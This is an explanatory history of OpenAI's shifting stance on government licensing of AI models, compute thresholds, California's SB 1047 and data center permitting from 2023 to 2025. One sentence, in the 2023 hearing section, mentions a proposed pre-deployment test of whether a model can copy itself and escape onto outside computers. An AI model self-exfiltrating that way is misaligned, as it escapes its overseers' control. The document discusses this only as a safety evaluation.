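# OpenAI on government licensing and data center construction, 2023 to 2026

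## 2023: OpenAI proposes a license for the most capable models

In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, he answered that a heavy-handed system of prior government approval would be "disastrous". *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) described the hearing as a notable shift in posture for some industry leaders.

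OpenAI began in San Francisco in 2015 under the control of a nonprofit. By 2023, Microsoft was supplying it with billions of dollars and with supercomputers. Its work is largely training big models, which requires many specialized chips in data centers that use a lot of electricity. A government can regulate the models, the computing power they use or the data centers, and it needs different legal tools for each.

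Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model, measured in arithmetic operations. A license is government permission that a developer must hold to build or release a model, and that the government can withdraw. A reporting duty is weaker because the developer must tell the government about a model or a computing cluster (a large group of connected chips) but doesn't need anyone's consent to proceed. A permit is permission to build or connect a physical facility, such as a data center, a power plant or a transmission line. A company could hold every permit for a data center and still lack a license to train a particular model there. It could also ask for easier permits and stricter licenses at the same time without contradicting itself.

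### The hearing of May 16, 2023

Altman appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law six months after the release of ChatGPT. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the technology's reliability, appeared with him. The session appears friendly in the committee's printed record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Richard Durbin, chairman of the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead to be regulated.

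Altman gave the fullest version of the proposal when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would make as king or queen for a day. He first called for a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. Second, he wanted safety standards that included tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before deployment. One such test would check whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Third, he would require independent experts to audit whether the model met the stated thresholds, in addition to any checks by the company or the agency.

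The proposal comes close to pre-release approval, a rule that forbids a developer to release a model until a government body consents. Altman did not settle whether the agency would have to approve each model or whether a licensed developer could release any model that passed the tests. The agency would have far more power if it had to approve each model, but nobody present pressed him on the question.

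The senators brought up nuclear power. Lindsey Graham noted that nuclear plants need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and asked whether AI tools should need a license too. Altman said yes, and agreed that the licensing agency should be able to put a developer out of business. Near the end of the hearing, Peter Welch made the comparison more broadly, saying that building any AI system should require a license, as building a reactor does, along with independent tests. Altman replied, "I think it's a great analogy."

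That reply is a weak guide to the scope of the proposal because Welch spoke of AI systems in general. Altman had already told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was not for what models could do at the time. He wanted it for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, and he was unsure how long that would take. By this account, the license would not have applied to any product then on sale, including OpenAI's.

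Montgomery, the only witness who resisted, told Graham that she did not think a new agency should regulate the technology itself. IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier uses. Hirono doubted that this could work for a general tool, since a system that writes jokes can also write material for election fraud. The main argument for regulating the model instead is that its developer cannot list in advance what people will do with it.

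In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a crucial threshold of capabilities. This was a little softer than his spoken request the same day for an agency with the power to revoke licenses, since registration may amount to no more than a reporting duty.

### Where to draw the line

Senator Jon Ossoff said any such law would need to define what it covered, and asked Altman to propose a definition. Altman offered two. The easier one was a compute threshold, which would apply a rule to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. He warned that the amount would have to change, and might have to come down as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a capability threshold, which would apply the rule to any model that can do certain things, however much compute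 went into it. He thought this would be harder to write but more accurate. When pressed for examples, he suggested to the Senate Judiciary Committee models that can manipulate a person's behavior or beliefs, and models that could help create novel biological agents.

The exchange did not address when a capability threshold could be applied. A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts, but can measure a model's capabilities only once the model exists. A capability threshold therefore works for a license to release a model, because the model can be tested first, but using one for a license to build a model requires someone to predict its capabilities before training.

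In its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), sent on June 12 to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, OpenAI supported a license to *create* certain foundation models, which learn from a large body of data and can then serve many purposes. The license would cover models "likely to prove more capable than models previously shown to be safe", so whether a model needed one would depend on a forecast of its capability. OpenAI also called the unusual scale of its computing resources a promising basis for extra obligations on companies like itself, which suggests that compute would have stood in for capability in practice.

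Altman sent the senators written answers on June 22. In *Questions for the Record* (2023), he modeled the licensing scheme on air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, industries where firms need a license to operate. The license could require firms to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art security and safeguards. He left open how to define the AI models that would need a license and how to avoid unduly burdening smaller firms.

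One of these written answers is less substantial than the testimony it was meant to expand on. Kennedy had asked for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before release. Altman described OpenAI's own procedure, which he called a snapshot of something under constant refinement. A safety board reviewed models that were likely to have much greater or newer capabilities. Sometimes the company set a numerical target, such as the share of harmful requests that a model should refuse, and sometimes it judged more loosely whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a stable point. This was probably an honest description of the state of the art in mid-2023. It also meant that the standards the agency was to enforce did not yet exist, and that in the written version the licensee would carry out the risk assessment itself.

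### What the license would have governed

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever extended the idea to international regulation. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) argued that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. An international authority would oversee any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, and could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could start complying voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. The three also suggested an agreed limit on how fast capability at the frontier may grow each year, which was more drastic than anything Altman had proposed to the senators.

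They thought such an authority might be workable because large training efforts are hard to hide, and said that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way". At the hearing, Altman had said that few firms make competitive chips and that the United States has power over the companies involved, so it could set standards that other countries would have to work with.

OpenAI's 2023 proposals therefore treated compute and electricity use as evidence that could help an inspector find out who was training what. The obligations fell on the developer and its model. The closest to an exception was in the June 12 comment, where OpenAI wrote that licensing requirements "at the computing provider level" could be a powerful complementary tool for enforcement. Those requirements would have applied to the cloud companies that rent out chips, but not to the data centers themselves. Altman left the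 idea out of the answers he sent the Senate ten days later.

Altman also did not ask the senators for help with construction, such as power, land or faster permits. He told them twice that OpenAI was so short of chips that it would be glad if people used its products less, but he offered this as proof that the company was not trying to capture its users' attention.

### Regulatory capture, small firms and China

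Welch asked the witnesses what could go wrong with an agency. Altman said a badly designed one might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress", or might impose requirements on small companies that only a firm like OpenAI could meet. He wanted regulation to focus on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and to leave room for startups, independent researchers and open-source work (models that their makers publish for anyone to use and modify), though these would still have to follow some rules.

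Marcus agreed with all of it and added regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the body meant to supervise it. He described a kind of greenwashing in which the government appears to act, little changes, and the paperwork keeps small players out. Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that agencies usually end up under the control of the interests they regulate, and that he would rather let injured people sue AI companies in federal court. Altman suggested that people might already be able to do so, and welcomed clearer laws. Marcus thought lawsuits would be too slow because they can take a decade.

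Vice reported in *The Defense Department Now Has GPT-4, Thanks to Microsoft* that a number of AI researchers saw Altman's position as an anti-competitive move that would raise barriers for smaller companies.

Altman made his plea for small firms before Marcus and Hawley spoke, but it was the best answer he had to them. A high threshold does protect a startup or university laboratory that never comes near it. OpenAI repeated the point the following week, when it opposed licenses and audits for anything below a "significant capability threshold". The threshold does much less for a company growing toward the frontier, the highest level of capability reached so far, because that company would come under the licensing agency just as it became a serious rival. It also doesn't address Hawley's worry about who would control the agency.

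An agency that has to recruit from the firms it supervises, or ask them for names, is open to capture even if everyone involved means well. At the hearing, Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to administer the rules. Altman, who had turned down the job himself, offered to send recommendations. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the session, later warned that the companies' scientists would easily outmaneuver any new agency that lacked enough scientific expertise of its own.

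The remark about China matters for what came later. In 2023, Altman raised it as one of several risks that the designers of an agency should keep in mind, and he still asked for the agency.

### Lobbying in Brussels and a pledge that disappeared

Five weeks after the hearing, a report seemed to show OpenAI working against its own request. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used European Commission documents to show that the company had pressed for changes to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. OpenAI did not want the law to treat general-purpose systems, such as its language model GPT-3, as "high risk", which brought strict transparency and human oversight duties. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote in a seven-page paper for officials. It also opposed an amendment that would have applied the label to systems whose output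 could pass for human work. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include that amendment and gave foundation models a shorter list of duties.

The report is accurate, but the first meeting with officials and the paper came earlier than many readers will have assumed. The meeting was in June 2022 and the paper is from September 2022, both well before Altman's testimony. OpenAI replied that it had commented at policymakers' request and that the law had changed a great deal since. Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments, so nobody can say how much OpenAI influenced the result. In May 2023, Altman told reporters in London that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply, then took it back.

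The two positions don't contradict each other, because OpenAI resisted duties in Brussels on products it was already selling and invited a license in Washington for models that nobody had built. But a company gives up much less by accepting a license for future models than by accepting duties on its current products. Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the campaign group Access Now, complained to Perrigo that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but refused to accept them as a legal minimum.

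In July, Bloomberg Law's *Internal Policy Memo Shows How OpenAI Is Willing to Be Regulated* (2023) revealed that OpenAI had drafted policy commitments supporting government licenses for developers of advanced AI. OpenAI wrote the draft after a White House meeting on May 4. Edwards (2023), in *Investigations Reveal OpenAI Supports Licenses for Advanced AI Tech Development*, quoted its pledge to work with governments toward "licensing requirements for future generations of the most highly capable foundation models".

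The final list, which OpenAI published in *Moving AI governance forward*, does not include the pledge. Its eight commitments include adversarial testing before major releases, protection of unreleased models against theft, and public reports on what models can and cannot do, but none concerns licensing. Since the White House coordinated the list among several companies, the omission is weak evidence that OpenAI had changed its mind. Other companies may have objected, or the administration may not have wanted the pledge. Still, the document allowed individual companies to make additional commitments, and OpenAI added none on licensing when it announced the list.

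### The executive order of October 2023

Congress did not create an agency, but on October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which imposed reporting duties without requiring a license. The order's text, as quoted in the Data Center Dynamics article *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*, set the threshold for reporting on models at 10^26 operations of training compute (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order thus used a compute threshold, which Altman had called the easiest to write, rather than the capability threshold he preferred.

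The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Section 4.2 set the threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for machines in a single data center. At that maximum rate, a cluster would reach the order's other threshold, 10^26 operations, in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. In practice it would take somewhat longer.

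The cluster rule went further than what Altman had asked of the Senate, because it brought the size and location of computing facilities under federal oversight even if no one had yet trained a powerful model there. But it only required owners to report, and the order left stronger controls to further study. The order gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how AI might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to send the president recommendations for regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication or use of models that posed such a risk (Federal Register, 2023).

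## 2024 to March 2025: OpenAI turns to data centers, energy and permits

In 2023, OpenAI asked the US government for rules on powerful models but for almost no help building data centers. By March 2025, its priorities had reversed. The first clear sign of this change came on July 25, 2024, when Altman wrote in the *Washington Post* that the world had to choose between a "democratic" AI, led by the United States and its allies, and an authoritarian one.

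Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, listed four requests. Altman wanted security strong enough to keep an American-led coalition ahead. He wanted "significantly larger quantities" of infrastructure, from data centers to power plants, and a policy on AI exports and foreign investment. He also wanted new ways to set global norms for AI, and gave as an example ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names. So he still had some kind of international body in mind, but ICANN doesn't inspect anyone, unlike the nuclear agency that he and his co-founders used as their model in 2023. Neither Ma nor GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* lists a license among his requests.

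Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that Altman was presenting AI as a national champion that the government should subsidize. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, Jason Green-Lowe, director of the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls but said those measures were not enough on their own.

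### The letter against California's SB 1047

California's legislature was meanwhile close to passing SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have put binding duties on developers of frontier models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's executive order, if that compute cost over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure.

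Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, outside auditors would check compliance every year. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model and be able to shut down that customer's work. The state attorney general could sue violators.

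Under the bill, developers would assess their own models and would not need a license or any state body's consent to release them. In that respect the bill was milder than what Altman had asked the Senate for, but it would probably have applied much sooner, because the next generation of models was likely to cross the threshold.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on August 21, a week before the final votes. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, focused mainly on who should regulate. He wrote that federal agencies have the expertise on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that states competing for the same few specialists would weaken everyone's oversight. He also argued that a patchwork of state laws would hurt the United States in its competition with China, and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California.

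Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because Kwon objected to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a new state board but had no specific complaint about the tests, the audits or the shutdown requirement.

OpenAI had also preferred federal rules in 2023, when it wanted a federal license. But no federal law existed to take the bill's place. Kwon pointed to the executive order, which he said contained "a series of voluntary commitments", although its reporting duties were mandatory. He also named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. He said they would give legal backing to the US AI Safety Institute (a federal testing body), widen access to research computing, and expand AI education. None of those aims would require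 a frontier developer to test a model or hold back a dangerous one.

Kwon said states could still pass some laws of their own, such as those on deepfakes and bias in hiring. He also suggested that they help build data centers and power plants. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

### Five gigawatts at a time

On September 12, 2024, Altman joined the heads of Anthropic, Nvidia and several power companies at the White House to discuss energy, permits and workers for large data centers. The White House (2024) announced a task force to coordinate data center policy across the government, federal help for the local authorities that handle permits, and a search for existing nationwide permits that could speed up construction. None of the measures concerned the testing or release of models.

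OpenAI then gave officials a paper promoting 5-gigawatt data centers, each using roughly the output of five nuclear reactors, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pitched White House on Unprecedented Data Center Buildout* (2024). OpenAI's *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024) estimated that one such campus would cover 30 million square feet, hold 2 million GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) and require $100 billion of investment. For comparison, Amazon's entire cloud business operated 38.2 million square feet, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Here's the 5GW, 30 million sq ft data center pitch doc*. Meyer's *OpenAI reportedly wants to build 5-gigawatt data centers* (2024) reported that experts doubted anyone could supply that much power.

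The paper gave officials estimates of jobs and economic growth for each of twelve states. In Texas, running a campus would support about 48,000 jobs and add some $20 billion a year to the economy. Only 4,000 of those jobs would be at the data center. OpenAI derived the rest from a model of how spending spreads through an economy. It assumed that each campus would earn $40 billion a year, a figure from its own analysis, so the promised growth depended on OpenAI's sales forecast.

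On November 13, eight days after the presidential election, OpenAI (2024) turned the pitch into five requests in its *Infrastructure Blueprint for the US*:

- AI Economic Zones, where states would get incentives to speed up permits for solar arrays, wind farms and idle nuclear reactors.
- A National Transmission Highway Act, to pay for power lines, fiber and gas pipelines and clear the way for them.
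- Government backstops for expensive energy projects, such as a promise to buy the power, which would make private investors more willing to lend.
- A compact with other countries in the Western Hemisphere to ease the flow of capital, supplies and skilled workers.
- Use of the US Navy's experience with small reactors in civilian nuclear construction.

The case for the transmission act was the most concrete. OpenAI cited estimates that about 700 gigawatts of solar power and more than 200 gigawatts of wind were waiting to connect to the grid. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the whole American AI industry would need about 50 gigawatts by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Blueprint’ Calls on US to ‘Act Big’ on AI*. If these figures are roughly right, the industry lacked permits and power lines, which the government largely controls, rather than planned generation,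 even though solar and wind farms produce well below their rated output on average.

The November blueprint did not mention licensing or an international agency. The proposed compact was international, but it was about building data centers, not inspecting models.

### The Economic Blueprint and a trade over state laws

In January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, OpenAI published *AI in America*, which it called its Economic Blueprint. The paper combined OpenAI's argument against state regulation with its earlier construction requests for economic zones, transmission and backstops, and added a proposal on frontier models.

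Under this proposal, developers could volunteer to work with federal agencies to define evaluations, test models and exchange information. The document gave the agencies no power to block a release. In return, participating companies would get preemption, a federal override of state laws, for the kinds of risk that the national security agencies were handling.

OpenAI no longer asked for government licensing of AI. Its closest proposal to an international agency was a US-led coalition that would work toward shared safety standards. In 2023 Altman had likened AI to licensed industries such as aviation and banking. The Economic Blueprint instead cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which made someone walk ahead of every car with a flag, and blamed regulation for stunting the British car industry. It proposed few compulsory duties, one of which was for AI companies to supply compute to public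 universities.

### Stargate

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order, including its reporting requirements. The next day, he announced Stargate, a data center venture, with Altman at the White House. OpenAI later used the name for its wider build-out.

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) said that the new company "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders were OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the software and cloud company Oracle, and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. SoftBank took responsibility for finances and OpenAI for operations. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, became chairman. Arm, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Oracle and OpenAI as technology partners.

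Work had already begun in Texas. Oracle's Larry Ellison said ten data centers of half a million square feet were under construction and that the number would grow to twenty (Gerut, 2025, *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project*). The first site was in Abilene, and the partners were looking for others around the country.

The announcement mentioned no money from the US government. Trump offered help with electricity instead. Scientific American reported that he promised to assist "a lot through emergency declarations". He also said he would let Stargate generate its own power, though MeriTalk noted that he gave no details. Just Security pointed out that some communities had resisted data centers because of the electricity and water they use. A federal declaration may do little about this opposition, since local governments make most US land-use decisions.

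### The March 2025 submission

On March 13, 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan, which the administration published that summer. Lehane (2025) based the argument for them on competition with China. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released its R1 model, which he considered at best equal to several American models. But he said R1 showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking.

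Lehane began with preemption. He counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year and proposed a voluntary partnership, run by the Commerce Department, as an alternative. Companies would keep the government informed about risks and new capabilities, and agencies would set up testing on their own secure premises. In exchange, the companies would receive classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from liability. That protection would include preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models, for which Lehane cited SB 1047 as an example. He conceded in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress.

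A reasonable argument for this trade is that federal agencies know things about weapons and foreign spying that a state attorney general does not, and that a company may share more if it does not fear a lawsuit. But the companies would give up very little. Lehane called participation "purely voluntary" and described no test result that would delay a release. Companies would have some incentive to join, because joining would exempt them from state safety rules without putting them under any binding federal rule.

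On export controls, Lehane asked for more government involvement. He wanted to keep the three tiers of the AI diffusion rule, a Biden-era regulation that sorted countries by how freely they could buy advanced American chips, but to change who belonged in each:

| Tier | Countries | Treatment Lehane proposed |
|---|---|---|
| I | Allies and others that commit to democratic AI principles and pose little risk of passing chips on | No national caps on compute, but possible security conditions, including a ban on Chinese equipment |
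| II | Countries that had failed to stop chips from reaching Tier III | Stronger controls, with a path to Tier I |
| III | China, a few countries aligned with it, and others under a US arms embargo | No access to American AI systems, strict controls on chips and perhaps wider ones |

The wider controls for Tier III could cover chips for running models at scale as well as training them, and also components used to make chips and data centers. Lehane proposed looser rules than before for most countries, but wanted the rules for China to be at least as strict as they had been. OpenAI stood to gain from a larger market abroad.

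His requests on permits went further than in November. He now proposed that the economic zones could exempt projects, possibly through a national security waiver, from the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they approve a project. He repeated the call for a transmission act, noting that a power line can take ten years or more to complete. He also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act to move orders for the gas turbines, transformers and switchgear that data centers need to the front of suppliers' queues, which would presumably make other buyers wait longer.

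Lehane endorsed forms of public financial support that the administration had already raised: a sovereign wealth fund, tax credits, loans, and government guarantees or commitments to buy computing power. He argued that data centers cost too much for newcomers competing with the established cloud companies. That is true of OpenAI, but a guarantee also moves part of the risk to taxpayers if demand for AI falls short. The remaining proposals were to protect the use of copyrighted works for training and to speed up the government's purchases of AI.

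OpenAI was now asking for opposite compute policies at home and abroad. Lehane proposed no compute threshold or reporting duty for large clusters in the United States, and he wanted the government to help companies build more of them. For other countries, he wanted Washington to decide who could have advanced chips and to set conditions on some of the data centers that held them. These positions are consistent if the main danger is that China catches up, but they fit less well with OpenAI's warnings in 2023. Those warnings were about what a very capable model might do or help someone do, and a model trained in Texas could be as dangerous as one trained elsewhere.

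### A compute threshold and a 1-gigawatt site

Construction on the scale OpenAI wanted would also have undermined the compute threshold in the 2023 order, had the order survived. Suppose, using round numbers that do not describe any real site, that a 1-gigawatt data center uses 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. It would hold 500,000 chips. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second, the site performs 5 × 10^20 per second and reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations in 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. OpenAI's figures for its 5-gigawatt campus imply 2.5 kilowatts per chip, which would raise the time for a 1-gigawatt site to 2.9 days.

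At the faster rate, one site could complete more than 150 training runs a year above the 10^26 threshold. A rule meant for the few most powerful models would start to cover routine ones, including many from companies well behind the frontier. Regulators could raise the threshold, but more efficient algorithms would be a reason to lower it, as Altman had warned the Senate, because they reduce the compute needed for any given dangerous capability. A fixed threshold can't account for both that decline and the growth of the largest training runs far beyond 10^26, and the two can happen at the same time.

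California's legislators had partly allowed for this. SB 1047 required a state agency to update the compute threshold every year from 2027. The bill's other condition, a cost above $100 million, would have had the opposite effect, excluding more models as chip prices fell. On the assumptions above, 10^26 operations take about 28 million chip-hours. If the market price of such a chip fell below roughly $3.60 an hour, the run would cost less than $100 million, and the bill would no longer cover a model just as capable as one it had covered at the old price.

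## May to December 2025: Altman rejects approval before release

Altman gave up on the licensing agency a month before he returned to the Senate. At the TED conference on April 11, 2025, interviewer Chris Anderson asked whether he still believed in it. Altman said he had learned more about how the government works and did not think it was "quite the right policy proposal", according to The Singju Post's *OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI, Safety and Power*. He still wanted outside safety testing of very advanced models, but suggested the companies might design the system themselves.

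### The hearing of May 8, 2025

Altman testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race", alongside Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Senator Ted Cruz, the chairman, opened by contrasting the light rules Congress gave the early internet with what he called Europe's command and control.

Cruz later criticized California's SB 1047, comparing it to a motor vehicle registry for AI models. He then asked Altman how much it would hurt America's chances of winning the race to follow the European Union and create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous."

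The question was leading, and it did not describe SB 1047 or the EU's AI Act, neither of which provided for government approval of a general-purpose model before release. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said immediately afterward that he didn't think anyone on his side was proposing European-style preapproval.

Altman said little more about approval and returned to an earlier question about China. He said that a developer needs compute, algorithms and data, and that if American rules held companies back on training data, construction or products, people would use something better from elsewhere. He was also nervous about standards "being set too early", and wanted the industry to work them out before a government body made them official.

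Altman gave a better argument when Senator Eric Schmitt asked what had gone wrong in Europe. He said OpenAI's new products often reached Europe late because of the long process before a model could be released, and that being months behind is painful for users there. This is a real drawback, but its size depends on how long a review takes and how many models need one. Nobody asked him about a quick review for only the few most capable models, which would have been closer to his own 2023 proposal.

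Cruz had asked Altman about approval by the government. Lima-Strong's summary above the transcript wrongly says Altman called it disastrous to require developers to vet their systems before release. Altman told Senator John Hickenlooper that external testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process.

Altman also accepted some regulation. When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, "some policy is good", though he had become more afraid of it going too far. He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk, and told Senator Cynthia Lummis that a single light-touch federal framework would be fine. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, to set standards. The other three witnesses said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be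 helpful", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

Altman was warmer toward NIST in his written answers, published in the US Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*. He wanted the agency to improve the science of testing models and help reconcile different countries' rules for frontier systems. He called OpenAI's work with the US AI Safety Institute a good model for a voluntary partnership.

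Altman still supported tests and outside evaluators, but unlike in 2023 he did not ask the government to make either compulsory. Hickenlooper had asked him about evaluations "done voluntarily". Schatz asked in writing whether OpenAI still stood by the voluntary commitments it had made under Biden. Altman replied only that the company continued to prioritize safe, secure and transparent AI. He did say that OpenAI would fulfill the commitments companies had made in Seoul in 2024.

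### What Altman asked for

Altman (2025) told the committee in his written testimony, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, that "infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it". He did not ask for licensing or any other rule on models. At the hearing he asked for faster permits for data centers and power, more chip manufacturing in the United States, freedom to train models on the same terms as foreign rivals, and easier immigration for top researchers.

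Altman expected the cost of AI to eventually converge on the cost of electricity, and said he could think of no more important long-term investment for the country than energy. He favored natural gas in the short term, with some solar, and hoped for advanced nuclear fission and fusion later. Smith said Microsoft usually got state and local permits in six to nine months, but a federal wetlands permit from the Army Corps of Engineers took 18 to 24 months.

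Senator John Curtis asked how to protect other electricity customers from the cost of data centers. Altman proposed building much more generation, which he hoped would lower everyone's rates. That could work over time, but households may have to pay for new power lines years before the extra supply arrives. Smith said Microsoft had asked Wisconsin regulators to raise its own rate so that its neighbors would not pay for grid improvements. Altman later wrote that OpenAI intended to work with utilities and regulators to avoid unfair costs, but he did not say how.

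In March, OpenAI had wanted to revise Biden's AI diffusion rule on chip exports. Altman now said he was glad that Trump planned to rescind it, though he accepted that some constraints would have to remain. He wanted model training, which he considered the most important work, to stay in the United States while partner countries hosted data centers for running the models.

Senator Edward Markey asked in writing how many gigawatt-hours OpenAI had used to train its recent model GPT-4.1. The answer in the US Senate record discusses efficiency at length but gives no number. Companies often keep such figures secret, and Markey was not a regulator. Still, in 2023 Altman and his co-founders had said that tracking compute and energy use could go a long way toward making international oversight workable.

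### The AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of recommendations, mostly for federal agencies, that did not itself change the law. OpenAI got much of what it had requested in March on permits and voluntary testing, but not the preemption it wanted in exchange.

| OpenAI's request in March | The July plan |
|---|---|
| Preemption of state frontier-model rules for companies that volunteer | No preemption. Agencies should consider a state's AI rules when they award discretionary funds |
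| Voluntary testing through the Commerce Department | Largely adopted, with evaluations for national security risks |
| Exemptions from environmental review | Partly adopted, through new exclusions for data centers and wider use of a fast-track permit process |
| AI Economic Zones | Not adopted by name, but agencies should offer federal land for data centers and power plants |
| A National Transmission Highway Act | Not adopted. The plan has general recommendations on the grid |
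| Tiered chip exports | Replaced by export packages for allies and tighter enforcement against diversion |
| Protection for training on copyrighted works | Not in the plan, though Trump argued for it in a speech that day |
| Faster government adoption of AI | Adopted |

The plan also recommended that agencies explore a nationwide wetlands permit for data centers, which would address the delay that Smith had described.

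Preemption failed in Congress as well. At the May hearing, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" for state regulation. Altman said he wasn't sure what that meant, but that one light-touch federal approach "sounds great". House Republicans then put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but he could not override them without Congress.

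### The October letter

On October 27, Lehane (2025) sent a new set of requests to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year. China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States 51, a difference he called the "electron gap". His target was roughly double the American figure and ten times the 10 gigawatts that OpenAI had promised for all of Stargate.

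The comparison is a little misleading because it counts capacity rather than electricity delivered, and most of China's new capacity was solar and wind. The American figure has the same problem, since Markey had told the May hearing that wind, solar and batteries made up 94 percent of new American capacity in 2024. A hundred gigawatts of nuclear plants would deliver several times as much electricity in a year as a hundred gigawatts of solar panels, and Lehane did not specify a mix of sources.

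He also asked Congress to widen the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit for semiconductor factories, to cover transformers and other grid parts, AI servers and AI data centers. Congress had raised the credit that July from 25 to 35 percent of a qualifying investment. Lehane put planned spending on the announced Stargate sites at more than $400 billion over three years. If all of it qualified, the credit would be worth at least $140 billion. Congress would probably allow much less, but the request was worth far more to OpenAI than its place in a list of manufacturing policies suggests.

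The permit requests were more detailed than in March. Lehane wanted shorter deadlines under the Clean Water Act, standard rules for backup generators, a fast track for simple projects waiting to connect to the grid, and the use of AI to speed up environmental reviews. He also supported a Texas method that lets large customers connect before grid upgrades are complete if they agree to use less power when supply runs short. Lehane said OpenAI had designed its data centers to comply.

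For models, he repeated the March proposal to trade voluntary testing for preemption, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute) now as the federal partner. He said federal rules should not "outpace consensus-based standards" and should include regular reviews and expiry dates. He pointed out that export rules can hinder safety tests involving weapons knowledge, and that companies need legal protection when they test whether a model will produce child abuse material. Both are good reasons to change particular laws, but they do not support preemption.

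### The dispute over loan guarantees

Nine days later, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps the federal government to help pay for chips. She said the government could provide a "backstop", or guarantee, so that lenders would charge less and lend more. After an outcry, she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had muddied her point. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI and that if one leading developer failed, others would take its place.

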